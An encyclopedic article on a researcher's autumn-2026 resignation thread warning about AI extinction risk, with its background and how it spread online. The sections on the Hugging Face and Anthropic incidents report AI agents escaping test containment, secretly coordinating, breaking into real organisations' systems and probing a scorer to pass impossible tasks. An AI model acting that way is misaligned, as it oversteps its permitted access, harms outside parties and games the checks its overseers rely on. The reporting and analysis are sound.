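# Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and the "preference cascade" over AI risk, autumn 2026

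## Who Jacob Coxon is and what he wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The opening post drew well over 100 million views within days. Commentators, including the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, described the thread as part of a preference cascade, in which each person who voices a hidden view makes it easier for the next to do so.

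OpenAI and Anthropic are American AI companies that build the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, respectively. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and the company has long pitched itself as the safety-minded one among the leading developers, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Gambling with our lives* for the Associated Press. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

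Readers need a few technical terms to follow what Coxon wrote. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text; later stages shape how it behaves. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when no one is checking. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research faster. No company had announced a working version of it when Coxon resigned, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already using AI to automate parts of model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

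### Career

The fullest account of Coxon's life is a Wall Street Journal profile, which ChinaTechNews (2026) retold in *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* The son of a professor of medieval German literature, he went to school in Oxford and came across *Superintelligence* there, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book arguing that a rogue AI could threaten human existence. He won a silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and a bronze the next year, then studied mathematics at Cambridge. He was graduating in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, which he remembers as the "wow" moment. For a while he lived among London's rationalists, a community that prizes explicit logical reasoning, and he used statistical models to trade energy commodities.

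Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field, and specialised in pretraining. "Jacob is building the brain," his former colleague Will DePue told the Journal; someone else then teaches it how to behave. DePue also called him a "normal researcher", who understood the risks much as his peers did and had never been their loudest critic. When members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, Coxon noticed but was not very alarmed. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow the technology if necessary.

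He moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because he thought it more open about the dangers. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, the research organisation METR had reported that the incident was worse than people first understood, and Coxon described his reaction as "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment." He took his worries to his bosses and briefly considered switching to safety research. He decided against it, telling the Journal that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

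Coxon resigned because of two conclusions rather than any single discovery. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview for TIME that The Bhutanese reprinted, that things were speeding up and that "they're not under control". As evidence of the acceleration, he pointed to mathematics. On the day he resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with some 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. Coxon feared that AI research would speed up as mathematics had, and that its advances would then accelerate it further. Asked whether he regretted his part in it, he said "Definitely", though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Booth thought the departure unusual because many of the most prominent researchers who had left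 with public warnings worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped to build the capabilities he was warning about.

### Time at Anthropic, and the equity

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies combined. Fortune's headline for Huamani's report wrongly placed all three years at Anthropic. Other accounts understated his time there. TechSpot (2026) dated his move to July 2026, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job".

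The best-sourced figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months. He gave it himself the day after he resigned, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. It agrees with the Journal's account, in which he changed employers in May. It also fits his statement that he left two months before reaching the six months employees must stay for their equity to vest. Had he started in July, he would have been about four months short. The Axios and Journal accounts probably both go back to Coxon, but TechSpot gave no source for July and Bremmer gave none for six weeks. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, suspected that some of the false claims came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He also called it absurd to describe someone with over two years on a technical team at OpenAI as entry-level.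 Marcus is a useful source here because he is a critic of Coxon's conclusions.

Sceptics have long argued that AI companies talk up the danger of their products to make them seem powerful and so raise their own valuations. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his shares vested, meaning before he had worked there long enough to keep them. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and presumably kept their stock.

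This is a good argument as far as Anthropic goes, but Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, and if frightening talk raises valuations, it might raise OpenAI's too. An OpenAI shareholder would presumably lose money, though, from the ban on improving models that he raises near the end of the thread. The forfeited shares are some evidence that he was sincere, but they have no bearing on whether he was right about the technology.

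### The seven posts

Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quoted most of the thread in order. In the first post, Coxon announced his resignation and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Both, he wrote, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios, however, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what was coming, and said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reported that Coxon had called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but had not called it fake.

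He then asked readers not to underestimate the technology's power. He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He said everyone had seen the progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing. There had been examples in hacking and science that summer, but it is harder to find anything that had happened by then to match his claim about power and resources.

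Coxon next wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it "could kill us all ...", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. He ended with his own view that no other human activity is as dangerous.

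The talk of a preference cascade depends on this alleged gap between private and public speech. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the label, saying he only repeated in public what researchers already tell one another. He acknowledged, as Gizmodo put it, that he was revealing no hidden secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He told Booth that anyone who doubted it had only to look at "the public statements of the CEOs". Booth gave the example of a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, signed by the chief executives of both companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Since the leaders had already spoken publicly, the gap Coxon described must be one of tone and urgency, which is harder to document than silence.

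Coxon gave different reasons why people at OpenAI and Anthropic carry on if they believe this. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, they reason that no other company will act responsibly, so Anthropic must build the technology itself despite the risk. But any competitor that distrusts the others can reason the same way, and then none of them stops. Coxon told Axios that the premise that others would not act responsibly was sometimes inflated by what felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China".

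He then turned to who should decide. He wrote that accepting the race and entering what he called the "endgame" was a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the messaging service where staff at these companies debate such questions. He also objected to any attempt to "speedrun alignment", a term from video games, where a speedrun is an attempt to finish as fast as possible. He thought a company should do that only if it has extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. This standard puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and it would apply even for someone who thought Anthropic was the best of the competitors.

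Coxon was more tentative in his proposals than in his charges. He wrote that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face incident had made pacing agreements, under which American companies would slow down together, more viable. However, he didn't feel that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he thought that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He told Booth that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, including by using their powerful internal models to speed up work on the next ones.

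Coxon ends the thread with an appeal to researchers at the AI companies. He asks whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a "rigorous understanding of its mind". RL, or reinforcement learning, is a training method that rewards a model for the results it achieves. He also asks whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead, but the wording is broader, since an employee can call for different conditions without quitting. The appeal responds to an attitude Coxon had met among his colleagues. He told Booth that many of those he consulted before leaving agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks, but they had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

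### Reported beliefs and Coxon's own predictions

In the most alarming sentence of the thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI hold a certain belief. Anyone can test this claim by asking them, and two current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him within a day. Their agreement does little to settle whether the belief itself is true.

Coxon's account has limits even as evidence of what people at the AI companies believe. He told Booth that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded because information leaked from it more often, which made its executives' true views harder to discern. Most of his three years were at OpenAI, so his better evidence about what executives privately thought probably comes from his four months at Anthropic. His phrase "the people building AI" also gives no number, and Huamani cautiously rendered it as "some" of those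 working on AI. Marcus, who liked the thread for what it revealed about thinking inside the two companies, considered Coxon well placed to describe views that were common there, though presumably not universal.

Coxon also makes his own claims that superhuman systems will come soon, that progress is not slowing, and that the world is not on track to prevent a global race. He went somewhat further in interviews. He told Booth that the escape of AI from human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people took some sort of action, and he saw "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". He gave no figure for either.

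Readers can't tell from the word "could" how likely Coxon thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 80 per cent can both truthfully say that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, pointed out that Coxon's wording is conditional and objected to repeating it as a date. Davila Montenegro argued that anyone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 still needs separate arguments that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then eliminate humanity, and the thread doesn't supply those arguments.

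Retellings blurred both distinctions. ChinaTechNews, for example, wrote that Coxon had "declared" that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, presenting a belief he had reported as his own assertion. Coxon blurred them somewhat himself. By 10 September he had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper, in Marcus's paraphrase, that the human species might not be here in five years. He was now giving his own view, though still only as a possibility.

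## Earlier warnings and the summer of 2026

Several people better known than Coxon had left leading AI companies with public warnings before him. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same thing. He thought Coxon's warning spread much further mainly because of its timing. The earlier warnings also differed from Coxon's in content, and some were easier to dismiss.

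### Resignations and statements before the summer

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist the press likes to call the "godfather of AI", left Google to speak freely about the technology's risks. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was decades away, but no longer did. Lichtenberg dates Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe to that interview, though Hinton may have given it later. His departure remained a reference point for years. But ChatGPT was then about five months old, and most people were still marvelling at it. As Lichtenberg points out, there was no public backlash to add weight to Hinton's warning, so he had to persuade people on its merits alone.

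On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Booth later cited. They included Altman, Amodei, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the head of Google DeepMind and more than 100 professors of AI. The signatories explicitly named extinction but gave no date and accused nobody. The statement spread through newspapers rather than a single post, so it has no view count to compare with Coxon's. Much of the coverage focused on the technology executives who signed, and some newspapers soon suggested that their motive was public relations or regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

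A year later, in May 2024, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers resigned in the same week. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left amid disputes over how much priority safety should get that followed the board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November. Jan Leike, who had run the company's "superalignment" team with Sutskever, made the sharper public criticism. He wrote in a series of posts on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted the last two words in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point" (quoted in Editor & Publisher, *A former OpenAI leader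 says safety has taken a backseat to shiny*).

Lichtenberg says Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and calls it nearly identical to Coxon's, but the two seem less alike than that. Leike's most quoted line was about priorities at one company, and a reader with no interest in AI could take it for an office quarrel. Lichtenberg himself says that much of the public saw Altman's removal as an internal corporate matter. Leike also joined Anthropic the same month, which implied that the problem was OpenAI and that a more careful company could do the work. Coxon had worked at both companies by the time he posted, and his accusations covered both.

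Mrinank Sharma's resignation was the closest in time to Coxon's. Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and on 9 February 2026 he published his farewell letter to colleagues. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026), he wrote that the "world is in peril" and that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". The article also mentions his concern about bioterrorism. Lichtenberg reports that the letter received roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours.

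Some of the press mocked Sharma's letter. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* called it "extreme vagueposting" and joked that Sharma had expressed deep concern for "something". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* dwelt on the four footnotes, the closing poem and his plan to become "invisible" and study poetry. Sharma did not make clear what he was accusing Anthropic of, if anything, whereas Coxon named two companies in his first post and said what he thought they were doing wrong.

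The view counts for Leike and Sharma may be inaccurate. Both come from Lichtenberg's article, for which Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool, though an editor checked the result. The article also refers at one point to 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which is a much larger claim. But even if the true figure for Leike were three times the reported one, Coxon's opening post would have had more than five times as many views.

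### The Hugging Face incident

AI companies themselves supplied much of the alarming news between Sharma's letter and Coxon's thread. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the sequence. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. These were warnings about what AI might soon do outside the laboratory, but in July OpenAI's models actually attacked another company.

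Hugging Face reported in the middle of that month that it had caught an AI agent inside its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its own models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so that it could measure the most they could do. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Newspapers and broadcasters used the word "rogue", as in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, written for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

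OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the unusual activity. But Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and had already gone to law enforcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. AI executives pressed for a fuller account. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Four days later OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Those services and Hugging Face would account for the figure of at least five companies in Semafor's report.

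The public learned the scale of the incident only on 26 August, when OpenAI published its own report alongside an independent one. For the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. An agent is a copy of a model working on a task, so a company can run thousands of agents from one model. OpenAI had mentioned only models in its first account, and many people pictured one or two agents. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on a shared message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents went on to take part in the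 attack.

News reports repeated these numbers quickly, with some errors. For example, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that the attack lasted six days. Wijk and colleagues date its start to 11 July, and it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. The six-day period covers the agents' use of the message board.

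In July OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

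Hundreds of agents attacked another company's computers to get a good mark, which is far from the takeover that people who fear extinction have in mind. The incident bears more directly on an earlier question in the argument, whether companies can contain their agents and notice promptly when they have failed. OpenAI did neither, so someone who expects future agents to be much more capable has reason to worry whatever the motive was. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose and that Hugging Face stopped the attack.

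The investigation's terms and methods leave some room for doubt about its details. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Because the records were so long, they relied on AI agents they described as "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, so the exact counts might be somewhat off. But the pressures they describe would mostly have led them to soften their criticism of OpenAI, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

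Some of the most troubling matters fell outside their remit. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI had described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz wrote that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it had discovered this only after the attack. He thought many people had become far more alarmed as the details came out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) sets out what OpenAI had still not disclosed after the August reports.

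*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used the same phrase on 1 September, and reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improved. Attentive readers already knew what Coxon meant when he wrote about "warning shots" a week later.

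### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. None had contacted Anthropic about the access, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed it.

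Anthropic argued that its case was different from OpenAI's, in which models had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left internet access open by mistake and told Claude that there was none, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. Semafor also found the episode less dramatic than OpenAI's and compared it to leaving a cage open.

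That explanation covers most, but not all, of what happened. In one incident, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on anyway. The newest of the three models stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic took some encouragement from this but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic was also arranging for METR to review the case, but until that review, the public had only the company's own account.

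The differences between the incidents probably mattered less to a general audience than the fact that two companies had reported them so close together. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), was as plain as those about OpenAI. In the agency's later report on Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) recalled that the two announcements had come about a week apart and had caused a stir. Both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Anyone inclined to blame the first incident on carelessness at OpenAI now had to explain a second one at the company that prided itself on being careful. Coxon accused the same two companies six weeks later.

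### The employees' letter

On 28 July, between these two disclosures, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

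The signatories asked for the option of slowing AI development, but did not say when it should be used. Several headlines missed this distinction, including *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Some wanted to go further. In a comment beside his signature, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

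The list was notable for including senior people from rival companies. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Leike, now at Anthropic, also signed. Willison (2026) reported that Sutskever, now at his new company, had signed too, and gave the total as 1,324 signatories on 2 August.

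Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July. It listed 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent), with workforce sizes taken from LinkedIn. These shares are weak evidence of what everyone else believed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and many employees may never have been invited to sign.

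Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. He also said that the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Support from company leaders made the letter more powerful, but it also meant that employees needed less courage to sign. An Anthropic researcher who signed below Amodei was hardly defying the company, so the letter is weak evidence of what employees would say if their employers disapproved.

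John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A view is common knowledge when the people who hold it know that the others hold it too, and know that the others know this. A public list of names is a good way to create it. By the end of July, an employee who worried about the pace of AI research could see that more than a thousand others in the industry did too.

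The letter was much less explicit about the danger and never mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz thought this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risks, and a blunter text would have attracted fewer important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the signatories were "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, which says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, he wrote, nobody would begin by saying that the bridge could improve commutes. Coxon's complaint in September that senior people softened their language for the press fits this letter fairly well, though careful wording can also come from honest disagreement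 among more than a thousand people.

Critics from the other side doubted the signatories' motives. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the charges as regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself, and said all of them had some merit. The signatories answered the last charge, the most awkward for them, by arguing that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less cautious one. O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement. He believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and suspected that some people looked for ulterior motives because the alternative was frightening.

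The idea of pacing had also reached state politics before Coxon resigned. A letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Its writers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they wanted the companies to begin at once.

### Public opinion on data centres

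While specialists argued about this, many Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. AI companies need data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity, and were building them across the country. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion turned in February and March 2026. The public had been split evenly three ways before then, but now a majority was opposed for the first time.

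By September, opposition to data centres was strong. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents said that it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 per cent against a data centre in their own area, which made data centres less welcome than nuclear plants. These figures measure slightly different things, since a person can accept that the country needs more data centres and still not want one nearby. They are also taken from the same Fortune article as the view counts, and deserve similar caution.

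People also acted on these views. In the first quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict construction, though both had welcomed the industry.

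None of this shows that Americans feared extinction. Someone who opposes a data centre because of the electricity bill may think AI will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone. Moving the building to another state would satisfy that person, but not someone who expects a superintelligence to escape human control. The two groups also disagree about who their allies are. Many who signed the July letter work for the companies that need the data centres, and Mowshowitz complained that some critics tried to discredit the letter by equating it with joining the "anti-datacenter crowd".

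Lichtenberg argues that the backlash against data centres gave Coxon an audience already disposed to listen. This is plausible, but the earlier cases fit it poorly. By Lichtenberg's own figures, Leike drew about six times as many views as Sharma, although Leike wrote when organised opposition to data centres barely existed and Sharma wrote just as opinion was turning. Perhaps the hostility needed several months to build. Or perhaps Sharma's letter was too obscure for anyone to do much with, and the later Hugging Face incident did more to prepare the public than the backlash did. The two causes may also have worked together. Someone angry about electricity prices could share Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly without believing anything he said about the end of the decade.

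## How the thread spread on X

Coxon published his opening post on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US time, from an account with few followers. The Wall Street Journal ran its interview with him at about the same time. The post got most of its views within two days, and by the weekend the count was barely rising. Critics noticed how quickly AI-policy advocates had shared the thread, and some suspected that the advocates or their funders had planned the whole thing.

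### The first hours

Coxon published the first post of his thread at 00:04:29 UTC on 9 September 2026. It was then 5:04 pm on Tuesday in California, 8:04 pm in New York and 1:04 am on Wednesday in London. Nolan dated the announcement to Monday, which is a day too early by US time. The time comes from the post's identifying number, 2097476196791709843, which encodes when the post was created. Dividing that number by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) and dropping the remainder gives 500,077,294,538, the number of milliseconds between 01:42:54.657 UTC on 4 November 2010 and the post.

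The most detailed account of the next half-hour is MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*. MindStudio sells tools for building AI software, and its article calls Coxon "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, so its details need confirmation. It reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, shared the post after about six minutes, and that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast "AI 2027", shared it after about ten. It says Peter Wildeford, who had commented on the July letter, also shared it within minutes, and a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, quoted it after about 27 minutes. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, also reports that three AI-policy accounts quoted the thread in the first 15 minutes.

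Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that same night. The Next Web had reported his reply by 07:33 UTC, seven and a half hours after the first post. He probably replied much sooner. An unconfirmed estimate puts his reply about 83 minutes after the first post, which could be checked using the ID number of his post.

If that estimate is right, the policy advocates had been sharing the thread for over an hour before Hubinger replied. It is unclear how far the thread had spread by then, because the earliest view counts date from later that night and combine views from before and after his reply.

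### View counts

Reporters and newsletter writers recorded the opening post's view count at different times, so its growth can be traced. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* (2026) gives a figure for the first night, which it credits to the entertainment trade publication Deadline. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* gives the count for Wednesday morning, and Hopkins' *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), a newsletter last edited at 19:45 UTC that day, gives another. The count was higher in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and slightly higher again in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, both from the same day.

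Three later counts can be dated reliably. The first appeared in Forlini's (2026) Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published at 4:24 pm New York time on the Thursday. Geudens (2026) reproduced the post with its counters on the Saturday in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, and paddo recorded the counters on the Sunday. The date of another figure, 133 million views, is uncertain because AInauten's *Jacob Coxon’s Anthropic Resignation Sparks AI Controversy Hits 133 Million Views* repeats a headline from the site Geeky Gadgets without giving its date.

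| When | Views of the opening post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 8–9 September | nearly 76 million | ContentGrip, from Deadline |
| 9 September, morning in the US | 86 million | Harding |
| 9 September, by 19:45 UTC | 104 million | Hopkins |
| 9 September | over 110 million | Axios |
| 9 September | over 115 million | Axios |
| About 10 September | 133 million | AInauten, from Geeky Gadgets |
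| 10 September, 20:24 UTC | over 150 million | Forlini |
| 12 September, by 13:32 UTC | 167 million | Geudens |
| 13 September, morning | 169 million | paddo |

Growth in the post's views had slowed sharply by the second day and almost stopped by the fifth. The post averaged at least 5.3 million views an hour over roughly the first 20 hours, up to Hopkins's count. The average fell to about 1.9 million an hour over the following day, up to Forlini's count, and then to about 400,000 between Forlini's count and Geudens's. Between Geudens's count and paddo's it was somewhere near 75,000, though rounding makes that figure very approximate.

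The post's spread may have begun to slow on the first morning. If "overnight" means until about 8 am in New York, the post averaged more than 6 million views an hour until then, and fewer than 4 million an hour from then until Hopkins's count that afternoon. That reading of "overnight" is a guess, but the later slowdown doesn't depend on it. About 62 per cent of the 169 million views came before Hopkins's count and about 89 per cent before Forlini's.

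News reports often gave outdated view counts. On Wednesday's programme, PBS News Hour put the count at more than 70 million, less than Deadline's figure for the night before. MindStudio made the opposite error, claiming over 130 million views "within a day" when the thread took only a few hours longer to reach that figure. Comparing reports of the thread's reach therefore requires knowing when each writer looked at the post, as well as when the report came out.

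### What the counts measure

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past without reading it or opening the rest of the thread. Repeat views also count, so someone who sees the post on a phone and later on a laptop adds two views, and someone who keeps returning to it can add many more.

Several writers treated these views as a count of people. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which is also well above Deadline's overnight count. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made the stronger claim that more than a hundred million people had read the post within a day. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who wants to see general AI built and is hostile to Coxon's position, so supporters were not the only people to inflate the number.

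The view and like counts set only wide limits on how many people saw the post. An account can like a post only once, so the likes imply that at least about 790,000 accounts saw it. The upper limit is 169 million people, one for each view, but it is very unlikely that nobody saw the post twice when it circulated widely on X for days. If viewers saw it three times on average, the audience was about 56 million people, a third of the number of views. That would still be a very large audience for seven posts by a researcher few people had heard of.

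The figure of 169 million views also covers only the opening post. The sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is in Coxon's third post, which X counts separately. Many people saw that sentence in a screenshot or a news report instead, and many others may have seen the opening post without reading further. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people encountered the claim about extinction on X.

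When the view count stood at 169 million, paddo recorded 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or one like for about every 214 views and one repost for about every 1,030. Geudens's counters from a day earlier show nearly the same proportions, along with 19,600 replies, one for about every 8,500 views.

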